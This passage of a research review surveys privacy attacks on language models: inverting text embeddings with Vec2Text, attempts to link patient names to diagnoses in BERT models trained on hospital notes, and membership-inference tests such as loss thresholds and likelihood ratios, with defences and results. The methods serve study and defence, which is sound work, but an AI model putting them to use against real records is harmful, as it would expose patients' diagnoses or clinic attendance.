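Seputis, Langerak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the Vec2Text experiments with the released networks. They recovered 94% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages, but found that the attack depends heavily on text length. The network trained on passages of up to 128 tokens recovered 4.8% of passages cut to 32 tokens, while the original team reported 60.9% with a network trained for that length. The attack also worked on text with no clear meaning. The OpenAI version, which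 was not trained on passwords, recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones from embeddings of a set leaked in 2015.

Newer commercial models are also vulnerable to the attack. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text on embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. The table gives the share of test texts, each 60 to 80 characters long, that Vec2Text recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization.

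| Text (800 of each) | GTR-base | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General prompts | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The rates are lower than the 92% partly because Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and kept one candidate at a time. Training the attack on the OpenAI model took about 62 hours on five GPUs, which a company or a determined criminal could afford.

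The health-related prompts were questions people had typed to a chatbot, chosen by keyword. Many probably began with the same few phrases, such as "What are the symptoms of", and Elaasar and Lopes suggest that this repetition may have helped the attack. They ran no comparison without the embedding, so some matches may reflect common phrasing the attack had learned more than the embedding itself. They also did not measure how often the attack recovered names, numbers or private attributes. For clinical text, the best evidence is still the 2023 test, which used short notes and an older embedding model.

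That test covered only the first 32 tokens of each note, and an embedding of a full discharge letter would be much harder to invert. A hospital that embeds its records sentence by sentence is therefore probably more exposed than one that embeds whole documents. Models that return a separate embedding for every token leak even more. *ctELM* cites 2024 work that recovered text from BERT's token embeddings.

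### Noise, rounding and adversarial training

A simple defence is to add a random number to each entry of an embedding before storing it. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues added standard Gaussian noise, scaled by a factor λ, and measured the effect on search and on Vec2Text. They scored search by nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents come first, and Vec2Text's reconstructions by BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100.

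| Noise factor λ | Search quality (nDCG) | Reconstruction (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Adding noise at λ = 0.01 lowers search quality by 2% and reconstruction by 87%, but the useful range of λ is narrow. An embedding from GTR-base has 768 entries and a length of 1, while the noise has a length of about λ√768, or 0.28 at this setting. At λ = 0.1, the noise is nearly three times as long as the embedding, and search stops working.

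Rounding needs no such tuning. Seputis and colleagues stored each embedding entry with 8 bits, allowing only 256 values. Across five document collections, BLEU fell from 36–63 to 16–27, while search quality changed by at most 0.005. The protection was weakest on a collection of short questions, where BLEU fell only from 35.9 to 27.3.

Both experiments probably overstate how well the defence works, because the attack was trained on unmodified embeddings. An attacker who knows that a database rounds its entries could retrain on embeddings rounded the same way. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that training with noise might improve recovery, and warn that a low BLEU score does not rule out coarser inferences, such as a patient's area of treatment. Any defence that preserves search is likely to allow such inferences. If a search for lung cancer still finds the right notes, their embeddings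 still encode that topic, and a classifier like Pan's could learn to detect it.

Adversarial training changes the embedding model itself. Song and Raghunathan trained their dual encoders together with a simulated attacker, which learned to predict the words or the author from the embedding. The embedding model learned to do its usual task while making the attacker fail, with a weight setting the balance between the two aims. This reduced the success of word recovery by about 30% and of author identification by about 80%. Hiding the author barely affected scores on four text-classification tasks. Hiding the words lowered them more, especially in the LSTM model, because those tasks depend largely on a text's words.

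The method hides only the secrets that the developer chose to hide, and a clinic that uses another company's model cannot apply it. Pan and colleagues also tried adversarial training, along with rounding, differentially private noise and removing the part of the embedding most related to the secret. All four defenses improved privacy but made the embeddings less useful.

### Input text and training text

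These attacks work because embeddings preserve much of the input text, including text the model has never seen. Song and Raghunathan recovered more than half of the words in sentences from books they had kept out of their dual encoders' training data. A high recovery rate is therefore not evidence that a model has memorised anything.

Nakamura and colleagues therefore separate attacks on input text from attacks on pre-training data. The two kinds of attack also need different defences. Differentially private training protects only training records, so it does not protect Ellen Marsh, whose message was not in the training data.

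Testing whether an embedding model has memorised its training data requires a different experiment. Song and Raghunathan checked whether neighbouring sentences had more similar embeddings if the model had trained on them. The attacker's true-positive rate exceeded the false-positive rate by less than 0.1 for pairs of sentences, and by up to 0.3 for whole books with unusual wording. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks (2025)* hides part of a training text before embedding it and tests whether the attacker still rates the original words above similar ones. Any such preference must come from something other than the visible text, so the researchers repeat the test without the embedding to check whether it comes from the attacker's own model. Lehman and colleagues trained classifiers on BERT's representations of patients' names and conditions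 to look for facts memorised from hospital notes.

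## Linking names to diagnoses in BERT models trained on hospital notes

Lehman and colleagues trained classifiers on BERT's representations as one of several tests of whether a hospital could safely release a model it had trained on notes that were not de-identified. Hospitals train BERT on their own notes because this improves clinical predictions, such as which patients will be readmitted within 30 days. Training is expensive, so other researchers would like to use the finished models. But de-identifying the notes first is laborious, and a hospital that plans to use a model only internally may skip it.

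### Putting names back into the notes

The team used MIMIC-III, in which placeholders replace patients' names, and filled the placeholders with fake names drawn from US census lists. Had they used real identifiable notes, nobody else could have repeated the work. Each patient's surname was unique, but only 11.5% of patients had a unique first name.

Hospital staff seldom write a patient's name in the text of a note. Of the 46,520 patients, 27,906 had a first name or surname in at least one note, and the team tested only these. Of these patients' 1,247,291 notes, 10.2% contained the patient's name. Only about 10,000 of 77 million sentences contained both the first name and the surname.

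The researchers scored the attacks against two lists of each patient's conditions. One came from the diagnosis codes in the patient's record, which follow the international ICD-9 system. The other came from MedCAT, a program that picks out diseases and symptoms in free text. MedCAT found 2,672 different conditions in the notes, with an average of about 30 per patient.

The main model started as Google's general-purpose BERT and continued pre-training on the notes for about 29 passes. Because names were so rare, the team also trained two artificial variants that should have made leaks more likely. For the Name Insertion model, they put the patient's name in front of every sentence in that patient's notes. For the Template Only model, they discarded the notes and wrote one sentence for each patient and each MedCAT condition, in the form "Mr. John Doe is a yo patient with pneumonia". ("Yo" is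 short for "year old". The age is missing because the team's preprocessing deleted digits.)

### Filling in the blank

In the simplest attack, the researchers gave BERT the same sentence with a patient's name filled in and the condition blank, and ranked the possible conditions by perplexity. As a control, they gave it only the blank. The table gives the average AUC over patients.

| Model | ICD-9, with name | ICD-9, blank only | MedCAT, with name | MedCAT, blank only |
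|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.614 | 0.496 | 0.529 | 0.472 |
| Main model, larger BERT | 0.654 | 0.560 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Name Insertion | 0.616 | 0.483 | 0.541 | 0.473 |
| Template Only | 0.614 | 0.615 | 0.784 | 0.595 |
| Frequency baseline | 0.926 | | 0.933 | |

No model came close to the frequency baseline. The baseline had an advantage because the team counted the conditions in MIMIC-III itself, but they thought counts from another source would probably be similar. An attacker guessing a patient's diagnoses would therefore have done better with a table of common illnesses than with any of the models.

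The main model still scored higher with the name than with the blank alone, 0.614 against 0.496. This difference may not reflect information about individual patients, because the control removed the words "is a yo patient with" as well as the name, and those words alone should make BERT predict a disease. A fairer control would have kept the sentence and replaced the name with another patient's.

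The name seems to have mattered a good deal only for the Template Only model. Its AUC on the MedCAT conditions was 0.784 with the name and 0.595 without, which Lehman and colleagues take as a sign that it had memorised links between patients and conditions. On the ICD-9 list, whose wording it had never seen, the name made no difference. When the team restricted the MedCAT test to conditions that fewer than 50 patients had, the model's AUC fell to 0.570, against 0.794 for the baseline. So even a model trained only on names and diagnoses revealed little about the rarer conditions, which are the hardest to guess without the model.

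### Probes, similarities and names

A model's internal representations might link a name to a condition even if its answers to one fixed sentence do not reveal the link. To test this, the researchers gave a small classifier, called a probe, BERT's representations of sentences that paired a patient's name with a condition, and trained it to predict whether the patient had that condition. They used 5,000 patients for training and 5,000 others for testing.

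On ICD-9 codes, the probe reached an AUC of 0.917, close to the frequency baseline. It did slightly better, at 0.932, when given the condition without the name. The probe had mostly learned which conditions are common, which it could do from its own 5,000 training patients regardless of what BERT had memorised. A probe on the original BERT, which was not trained on hospital notes, scored 0.917 from the condition alone.

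The team then removed the advantage of knowing how common each condition was. They trained a separate probe for each of 200 conditions, from rare to common, and used it to rank patients by how likely they were to have that condition. Because each ranking covered a single condition, a probe could only do better than chance by using information about the patients. The average AUCs for the main model, its larger version and the Name Insertion model were between 0.44 and 0.58, around the 0.5 expected from guessing.

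Another test compared embeddings directly. Abdalla and colleagues had found that static word embeddings, such as GloVe's, leaked links between patients and conditions in a private set of records. Lehman and colleagues therefore measured the cosine similarity between a patient's name and each condition, and subtracted the average for conditions the patient did not have from the average for those the patient had. A positive difference suggests a leak. For the main BERT model, the difference was −0.010 on ICD-9 codes, and −0.007 after name insertion. For word2vec, which produces static embeddings, it was between 0.017 and 0.019 after name insertion. Unlike any of the BERT differences, this is positive, but it is small relative to its standard deviation of about 0.04.

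The researchers also tried the easier task of detecting whether a name had appeared in BERT's training notes. They trained a classifier on BERT's representations of names to separate the 27,906 patients whose names occurred in the notes from the rest. Its AUC was 0.508, against 0.498 for the original BERT. In a related test, they gave the model a first name and measured how well it predicted the surname. The main model scored 0.503, the Name Insertion model 0.517, and the Template Only model 0.733.

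The 0.517 result is odd because that model was trained on notes with the patient's name at the start of every sentence, often hundreds of times per patient, yet it barely favored real patients' surnames over others. Either BERT is very bad at retaining names in running text, or the test was too crude to detect what it had retained.

### Generating notes from BERT

The GPT-2 attack worked by generating text, which BERT was not built to do. *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak* (Wang and Cho, 2019) proposed a method for this, and all the studies of generated clinical text in this section use some form of it. The method starts with a row of blanks or a sentence. The program picks a position at random, hides whatever is there, uses BERT to predict the word from all the others, and draws a new word from that prediction. After several hundred steps, the row usually reads as a sentence.

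Wang and Cho found BERT's sentences more varied than those of OpenAI's first GPT model but slightly less fluent, with human raters scoring them 2.65 out of 4 against 2.80 for GPT. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) points out a more serious problem for privacy tests, which is that the sampling procedure does not draw from the probability distribution Wang and Cho had defined for BERT. So if a statement about a patient rarely appears in the output, that is a poor guide to how strongly the model has stored it.

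Lehman and colleagues generated 500,000 samples of 100 tokens from each of three models: the main one, the Name Insertion model and the original BERT. As in the GPT-2 attack, they ranked the output by comparing two models, moving names up the list if the hospital-trained model assigned them a much higher probability than the original BERT did. Of the top 100 names from each model, 16 from the main model, 84 from the Name Insertion model and 34 from the original BERT belonged to patients in the notes. The original BERT was not trained on the notes, but the ranking may explain its 34 matches, because the researchers used the hospital-trained model to rank its samples.

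Of the main model's generated sentences that contained a patient's name, 23.5% also contained a condition that the patient really had. The figure was 12.2% for the original BERT and 4.2% for the Name Insertion model, which generated many names but few conditions.

Lehman and colleagues called the match rate of nearly one in four intriguing but inconclusive. Thirty-two of the MedCAT conditions each belonged to more than 10,000 of the 27,906 patients, so assigning one of these to a random patient would be right more than a third of the time. A sentence with only a first name is even easier to match by chance, because many patients share it. If three patients are called Ellen and each has a one-in-three chance of having edema, there is a 70% chance that at least one of them has it. Some of the supposed names were also ordinary words such as "young" and "date", and some of the supposed conditions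 were misread abbreviations.

A model that had learned only the style of hospital notes and which illnesses are common in intensive care could therefore have produced the 23.5%. To distinguish this from memorized links between names and diagnoses, we need to know how often the model attached a wrong condition to a name.

### Better samples from the same model

Vakili and Dalianis (2021), in *Are Clinical BERT Models Privacy Preserving?*, supplied that number. They tried to strengthen the reassuring results by sampling better text from Lehman's main model. The earlier team had run only 500 steps per sample and allowed only the 40 most likely words at each step. As a result, 5.5% of their sentences still contained unfilled blanks, and some words occurred unnaturally often.

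Vakili and Dalianis ran 1,500 steps and drew from a wider choice of words. One version sampled from the 1,000 most likely words. Two others used nucleus sampling, which samples from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95% or 99%. They generated 50,000 samples with each version and processed them exactly as Lehman's team had. The table gives the share of sentences with a patient's name that also contained a correct or incorrect condition for that patient.

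| Samples | True condition | Wrong condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues, 40 likeliest words | 23.5% | 28.3% |
| 1,000 likeliest words | 24.1% | 28.3% |
| Nucleus sampling, 99% | 24.7% | 28.3% |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 25.5% | 29.3% |

In every set, wrong conditions were more common than true ones, and an attacker would have no way to tell which were true. The ten most common conditions made up most of those in the generated text, and many were vague, such as "pain" or "edema". About a tenth of the sentences that seemed to link a patient to a condition did so only because they contained the word "Max".

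The new samples were closer to real notes on most measures of style, but the share of true conditions hardly changed. Vakili and Dalianis conclude that bad sentences alone did not cause the weak results, and that BERT's poor writing is good for privacy. But they also print an example that the model seems to have memorised, in which the surname Coleman appears with a description of jerking movements from a clinical note. A handful of such cases would not show up in an average over thousands of sentences, and the study has no method for finding them systematically.

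### The KART experiments

An attacker who holds the de-identified notes starts with an advantage over one who must generate everything. Nakamura and colleagues included such an attacker in their scenarios, using MIMIC-III with their own set of dummy names. They ran two quite different experiments, in successive versions of their paper.

In the earlier study, the attacker tries to restore names removed from the text. The researchers took passages that began with a patient's name, age and sex, blanked out the name, and had BERT score about 494,000 candidates (602 first names combined with 820 surnames). They compared a model trained on notes with names, one trained on notes without them, the original BERT, and a baseline that ignores the passage and lists the most popular names in the United States.

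The largest test had 130 passages. The correct name was among the top 10,000 candidates for 30% of the passages with the model trained on text containing the names, 10% with the model trained without them, and 16% with the original BERT. With a list of popular names, the figure was 40%. The correct name was among the top 100 candidates for two patients with the model trained on the names and for four with the list of popular names.

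The model trained with names clearly did better than the one trained without them, but it could have improved simply by learning which names are common, without memorizing anything about individual patients. The researchers found that its predictions followed the popularity of names in the US more closely than the other models' did. The program that generated the dummy names evidently used popular ones more often too, since a list of popular names did so well.

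The later experiment had eight scenarios. The team trained two BERT models from scratch, so that no name in the output could come from the Wikipedia pages and books that Google had used to train the original BERT. They gave each model a 128-token template that began with a name, an age and a sex, followed by "presented with" and 116 blanks. They filled the blanks using Wang and Cho's method, and a program called MetaMap then picked out the diseases.

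When the attacker knew the names, each model wrote 10,016 documents. The model trained with names produced 27,283 name–disease pairs, of which 352 (1.29%) were correct, and the model trained without names produced 25,685, of which 306 (1.19%) were correct. Attackers achieved these rates without the notes. The difference of 46 correct pairs is less than twice the difference of about 26 expected from chance alone.

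Holding the de-identified notes raised the rates to 3.50% and 3.14%, though the attacker used them only to throw out diseases that did not occur in them. This cut the first model's pairs to 10,065 and left the same 352 correct ones. An attacker could surely make more use of the notes, for example by matching a patient's age or the date of a visit. Nakamura and colleagues also say that more prior knowledge could make the attack stronger.

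Attackers who did not know the names did worst. They generated 111,968 documents from the model trained with names and got 2,789 pairs with a plausible name, but none of the pairs were correct. They generated 310,016 documents from the model trained without names and got no plausible names.

### Why the attacks may have failed

Three independent teams attacked BERT models trained on hospital notes and recovered almost no information about individual patients. The several possible reasons have very different implications for anyone considering releasing such a model.

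One explanation is that names appear too rarely in the notes for a model to link them to diagnoses. Tests on the artificial variants suggest this is not the full explanation, since putting the name in front of every sentence changed most of Lehman's results very little. The Template Only model did link names to diagnoses, but its training data were unlike any hospital's.

The variants' results may differ because of the other words in the sentence. In a real note, the words around a diagnosis (a drug, a symptom, a test result) usually help to predict it, so the model can do well without using the name. In a Template Only sentence, the name is the only thing that distinguishes one patient's conditions from another's. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' portal numbers followed the same pattern. If so, a hospital whose notes mention names more often would not necessarily have a BERT model that leaks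 more, but lists or forms that put a name beside a diagnosis with no other context would be riskier. Lehman and colleagues warn that notes from other hospitals might give different results.

BERT only has to predict the words that are hidden from it, whereas an autoregressive model has to predict every word on every pass. Lehman's team also used static masking, which means they made three copies of the notes with different words hidden in each and reused those copies throughout training. If each copy hides 15% of the words at random, about 61% of words (0.85³) are never hidden, so the model never has to predict them, however long it trains. The team lists static masking among its limitations, and the artificial variants don't test its effect.

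Evidence from other models also indicates that masked training reduces memorisation, at least for some attacks. Carlini and colleagues found far less verbatim recall in T5 than in GPT-Neo. Luo and colleagues found that diffusion language models, which also learn by filling in hidden words, revealed much less personal information than autoregressive models when both had to continue a text from its beginning.

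But masked models are better suited to filling in blanks than to continuing a text. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, note that earlier extraction studies on BERT all had negative results, and report that extraction succeeded on two large diffusion models. They fine-tuned one of them, the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA, on 10,000 Enron emails, then blanked out only the email addresses or phone numbers and gave the model the text on both sides. It restored 40.5% of the addresses and 28.9% of the phone numbers exactly, compared with 1.4% and 0.3% before fine-tuning. When LLaDA was given only the text before the address, it restored 16.3%.

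The model may have guessed some of the addresses, since fine-tuning on Enron emails also teaches it the company's address format. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the phone numbers. The result does not carry over directly to BERT, because LLaDA is about 70 times the size of the smaller BERT and was trained on texts with anywhere from a few to all of their words hidden. But it does show that learning by filling in blanks does not in itself prevent a model from disclosing private data.

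**Weak text generation** can explain only the failures of tests that used generated text. The fill-in-the-blank tests and the probes also failed, though they required no generation, and Vakili and Dalianis improved the generated text without finding more leaks. This is therefore the least convincing explanation, though the doubts about what Wang and Cho's samples represent still apply to both studies.

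A fourth null result comes from outside medicine and shows how hard they all are to interpret. Diera, Lell and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization of Named Entities in Fine-tuned BERT Models*, fine-tuned BERT on Enron emails and on blog posts, generated 20,000 samples from each version, and searched them for names and other details that occurred only in the fine-tuning data. On the emails, BERT produced 2.3% of the people's names after full fine-tuning and 4.1% with no fine-tuning. The base model can only have produced them by chance, from common fragments of names. But the fine-tuning trained the model to sort texts into categories, not to predict words, and the team had to put back the original word-predicting layer to generate text. The experiment is therefore not a strong test of whether BERT can store names, because the training task did not require it to.

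**Small models.** The smaller BERT has 110 million parameters. Larger models generally memorise more, and *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that they memorise faster under masked as well as autoregressive training, at least on a large dataset. Size is probably not the whole explanation either, because Subramani and colleagues extracted a few per cent of personal details word for word from an autoregressive model with only 160 million parameters.

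Lehman's evidence on model size is mixed. The larger BERT was better at filling in the blank, with an AUC of 0.654 compared with 0.614 for the smaller one, but it was no better in the probes or at recognising names, and a version that trained for longer did worse. Both artificial variants used the smaller BERT, so they don't show whether a larger masked model would have learned the links in the Name Insertion data.

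Lehman and colleagues used a few fixed sentences and standard probes, and wrote that more sophisticated methods might succeed. Later work supports that possibility. *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition* (2024) studied BERT-type models trained to mark names in text. It compared how well five hand-written prompts and 400 machine-generated ones could distinguish names in the training data from other names. Many of the generated prompts did significantly better, and some improved further when the researchers deleted words until the prompt was no longer grammatical. A few ordinary sentences, like those Lehman's team used, may easily miss what a model has stored.

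In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022) ran a stronger test of whether a given note was in the training data on Lehman's models, and raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.90. The models had therefore retained a good deal about individual notes. The null results can't mean that BERT kept nothing about particular patients, though this test doesn't show that anyone could use a name to extract a diagnosis.

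The artificial variants cannot help here, because they change the training data but not the attacks or what the attacker knows. In Lehman's tests, the attacker knew little more than a name, far less than Ronaghi and colleagues' attacker, who had appointment details.

### What the researchers advised

The three teams drew different conclusions from similar numbers. Vakili and Dalianis judged the risk of a successful extraction attack on a BERT model to be small, and much smaller than for GPT-2. Nakamura and colleagues thought their models were probably low-risk, and suggested that automatic de-identification might be good enough for training a model that a hospital intends to release, even if it is not good enough for publishing the notes. They added that the risk matters even to hospitals that plan to keep a model private, because someone may steal it or upload it to a public site by mistake.

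Lehman and colleagues were the most careful in interpreting their results. They failed to recover diagnoses reliably, but concluded only that doing so is not trivial. They still advised researchers to "err on the side of caution" and to consider releasing only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

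## Testing whether a patient's record was in the training data

Someone who already has part of a patient's record can test whether a model was trained on it. This is generally easier than getting a diagnosis from a name. Suppose a developer announces that it trained a model on the notes of an HIV clinic. Anyone who can show that Ellen Marsh's record was among those notes learns that she was a patient there, even if the model never outputs anything about her. Vakili and Dalianis (2023), in *Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy-Preserving Language Modeling Fails*, consider this less serious than extraction, but note that it could reveal which clinics a patient has visited.

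The attacker needs the record because the test measures how well the model predicts a given text. This often makes the attack pointless, since anyone holding a page of a patient's HIV notes already knows the diagnosis. The danger comes from text that looks harmless. If her family doctor wrote a summary listing asthma and a penicillin allergy, and an HIV clinic pasted it into its own notes, an employer with a copy of the summary could test it against the clinic's model for evidence that she is a patient there.

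Auditors, who already hold the records, also use these tests to find out how much a model has retained. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) warns that hospitals often train models on small groups of patients, which tends to increase memorisation.

### Comparing the loss with a threshold

Models usually predict their training text slightly better than other text. The simplest test therefore computes the model's loss e(x) on a text x, and guesses that x is a member (that it was in the training data) if

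e(x) < μ

where μ is the model's average loss on its training data. Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, measured leakage as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate:

leakage = Pr(guess "member" | member) − Pr(guess "member" | non-member)

If the test flags 60% of the training texts and 55% of the others, the leakage is 5%. Guessing at random gives 0.

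Researchers continued the pre-training of BERT, GPT-2 and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) on hospital notes, using 70% of the patients for training and the rest as non-members. They tested attacks based on the loss and others that use the model's internal values. The strongest attack used gradients, the adjustments that training on a text would make to each parameter, which tend to be smaller for text the model has already learned. BERT has 110 million gradient values for each text, so the researchers condensed them into 202 numbers and trained a simple classifier on those.

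GPT-2 had the highest leakage, 7%, when the attacker could see the gradients, compared with about 2% for smaller models. DistilBERT leaked least on average. BERT also leaked less than GPT-2, although the two are of similar size. Jagannatha and colleagues suggest that BERT's random masking helps reduce leakage, because the attacker does not know which words were hidden during training and has to hide a different selection.

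Leakage was higher when the attacker averaged the loss over all the texts from one hospital admission, and higher still over all of a patient's texts. Some passages are easier to predict than others whether or not the model was trained on them. Averaging evens out these differences, so an attacker with more of a patient's text has an advantage.

Patients with rare combinations of diseases may be more exposed. Jagannatha's team estimated the probability of each patient's set of diagnosis codes from how common each code was, and divided the patients into up to 100 groups by rarity. For most models, after the first pass through the data, leakage was higher in the rarer groups. But this calculation makes almost any patient with many diagnoses look rare. These patients probably also have more notes to average over, so the amount of text may explain part of the higher leakage.

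The researchers advised aiming for less than 1% leakage in medicine, and said that models with 7% needed more study before release.

### Adding a reference model

A loss threshold does not distinguish text the model has memorised from text that is easy to predict. In the invented example below, a hospital model was trained on an unusual passage about Ellen Marsh but not on a standard paragraph of discharge advice.

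| Text | In the training data? | Loss, hospital model | Loss, reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge advice | No | 20 bits | 21 bits | −1 |
| Ellen Marsh's history | Yes | 60 bits | 90 bits | −30 |

With a threshold of 40 bits, the loss test misclassifies both the discharge advice and the patient's history. A reference model trained on neither text shows how hard each one is to predict. The discharge advice is easy for both models, but the patient's history is far easier for the hospital model than for the reference model, which suggests that the hospital model trained on it.

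The likelihood-ratio test uses this difference. If p(s; θ) is the probability that the target model gives to text s, and p(s; θ_R) the probability that the reference model gives it, then

L(s) = log [ p(s; θ_R) / p(s; θ) ]

and the attacker guesses that s is a member if L(s) is at or below a threshold t. With base-2 logarithms, L(s) is the target's loss minus the reference's loss, the last column of the table. A threshold of −10 classifies both texts correctly.

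Mireshghallah and colleagues applied this to BERT, which gives no probability for a whole text. They instead hid a random 15% of the tokens, added up the negative log-probabilities BERT assigned to the hidden tokens, and averaged the total over ten such selections. Turning this score into a true probability would require dividing by a sum over all possible texts, which is infeasible. But the sum is the same for every text, so it shifts every log ratio by the same amount and does not affect the comparison.

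They attacked Lehman's models, using 4,072 passages from the training notes of 99 patients and another 4,072 from 89 other MIMIC-III patients whose notes were not in the training data. Their reference model was a BERT trained on about four billion words from PubMed, a database of medical research. To choose the threshold t, they scored notes from outside the training data and picked the value that would wrongly flag a chosen share of them.

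| Measure | Loss threshold | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, single passages | 0.662 | 0.900 |
| Training passages found at a 10% false-positive rate | 15.6% | 79.2% |
| Training passages found at a 1% false-positive rate | 1.1% | 60.4% |
| AUC, all of a patient's passages together | 0.915 | 0.992 |

The test also works with a non-medical reference model. With Google's original BERT as the reference, the AUC was still 0.883, though the test found 71.5% of the training passages at a 10% false-positive rate instead of 79.2%. A reference trained on similar text works better because it separates ordinary from unusual medical writing. The size of the target model had little effect on the results.

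On the Name Insertion model, the loss test's AUC fell to 0.561 while the likelihood-ratio test's rose to 0.960. Putting a hard-to-predict patient name in front of every sentence raised the average loss on training passages from 1.61 to 2.14, which made them look less like training data. The reference model corrects for this because the names are even less probable under it. However, only the training passages had names in front, and the target model may have learned to expect a name there. Some of the 0.960 could therefore come from recognizing the format rather than any patient's record.

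### False positives

Even with an AUC of 0.900, false alarms outnumber correct identifications when few of the people tested are in the training data. If 1% of those tested attended the clinic, only 7% of the people flagged at Mireshghallah's 10% false-positive rate would be clinic patients, and 38% at a 1% rate. With the loss test at the 1% rate, about 1% of those flagged would be patients, no better than picking people at random.

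Two tests with similar AUCs can differ greatly at low false-positive rates, because AUC averages over all false-positive rates. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on 10,000 news passages and compared its loss with the original GPT-2's. This test had an AUC of 0.773, but at a 1% false-positive rate it found only 2.0% of the training passages, twice what guessing would find.

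Their own test looks only at tokens that the fine-tuned model gets wrong. Where it predicts correctly, the original model usually did too, so fine-tuning had little to change. Where it is wrong, training on the text will still have raised the probability of the right token, though not enough to put it first. The score is

EZ = P / N

where P adds up the rises in log-probability at these tokens since fine-tuning and N adds up the falls. Rises of 3, 2 and 1 bits and one fall of 0.5 bits give a score of 12. A text from outside the training data, with rises and falls about equal, would score near 1. On Wikipedia passages, this found 66.3% of the training data at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method. The attacker needs only the original model and the probabilities that both models give to each token.

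The fine-tuning method mattered more than the model's size. On another set of news articles, the test found 82.6% of the training passages when Ilić and colleagues adjusted all of GPT-2's parameters, and 1.5% when they used LoRA. For Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%. They tried only one LoRA configuration.

### Changing the names in a record

Some researchers use membership tests to compare privacy protections, assuming that a safer model should give a lower score. Vakili and Dalianis tested this assumption for pseudonymisation, which replaces names with realistic substitutes. They took 236,114 passages containing names from the notes that Lehman's team had used for training, and made a second version with different names. The model had trained only on the first version, so that version represented the pseudonymised copy of the hospital records and the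 second represented the originals.

Vakili and Dalianis then ran Mireshghallah's test on both. The AUC was 0.882 with names the model had seen and 0.865 with names it had not seen. The model could not have leaked the patients' names in the second case, yet the score barely changed. The test scores a whole passage, and a name makes up only a few of its tokens. Vakili and Dalianis conclude that the test may be inadequate for measuring whether a model protects names.

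Their argument holds only if a note is not sensitive once nobody can tell whom it describes. This seems right for someone trying to extract names from the model, but the employer holding Ellen Marsh's summary already knows whom it describes. For that attacker, an AUC of 0.865 means that replacing her name before training would have done little to hide that the clinic used her record. The test is therefore a poor measure of leaked names, but its result still indicates a risk of revealing whose records were used in training.

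### Tests on large pre-training sets

Outside medicine, researchers have disputed whether membership tests work on large models at all. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) note in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that several studies reported AUCs of around 0.8 by comparing text from before a model's training cut-off with text from after it. Those texts differ in ways unrelated to the model. In *SoK* (2024), a review of such tests, Meeus and colleagues trained a classifier on the words in each text, with no access to the language model. On old books, it separated supposed members from non-members with an AUC of 0.97. It still scored 0.89 after they cut the first and last tenth of each book to remove standard publishing text.

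Dates are only one cause of differences between the two sets of text. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) also identifies small differences in how researchers copy and clean the texts, and unusual texts that are easy to tell apart even when the averages match. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences of this kind in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it examined.

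The same error can occur with medical notes. When Mireshghallah and colleagues took non-members from i2b2, a set of notes from a different source, instead of MIMIC-III, the AUC of the plain loss test rose from 0.662 to 0.812. The model was the same, but the new non-members were less like its training data.

When researchers remove these differences, tests often perform near chance. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction from Large Language Models* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) cites a 2024 benchmark by Duan and colleagues that took members and non-members from the training and test portions of the Pile. Existing tests often did little better than guessing on this benchmark. Critics replied that such a benchmark deliberately makes the task harder than it would be in practice.

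*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can tell how well any test works without a proper sample of texts that could have been in the training data but were not. A hospital can create such a sample by holding back some patients' records before training, as Jagannatha and colleagues did, but a patient who suspects that a company used her record generally cannot create one. For models with public training data, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, get the sample by using copies of the model saved during training. A copy saved halfway through has not yet processed the second half of the data, so texts from that half can serve as non-members.

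### Training many reference models

Attacks might also have performed poorly because they were weak. The strongest attacks require training many reference models, which takes more computing power than most researchers have when the target is a large language model. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to find out how much the attacks that use less computing power had missed.

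The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) tests whether a model trained on a particular text. Each reference model trains on a random half of a pool of texts, so about half of them train on any given text. The attacker compares the target model's loss on the text with the losses of the reference models that trained on it and those that didn't. Suppose the models that trained on the text have a loss of about 90 bits and the others about 94, with little variation within each group. If the target's loss is 91, it probably trained on the text. One reference model shows roughly how hard a text is to predict, whereas many also show how much training on the text changes a model's loss.

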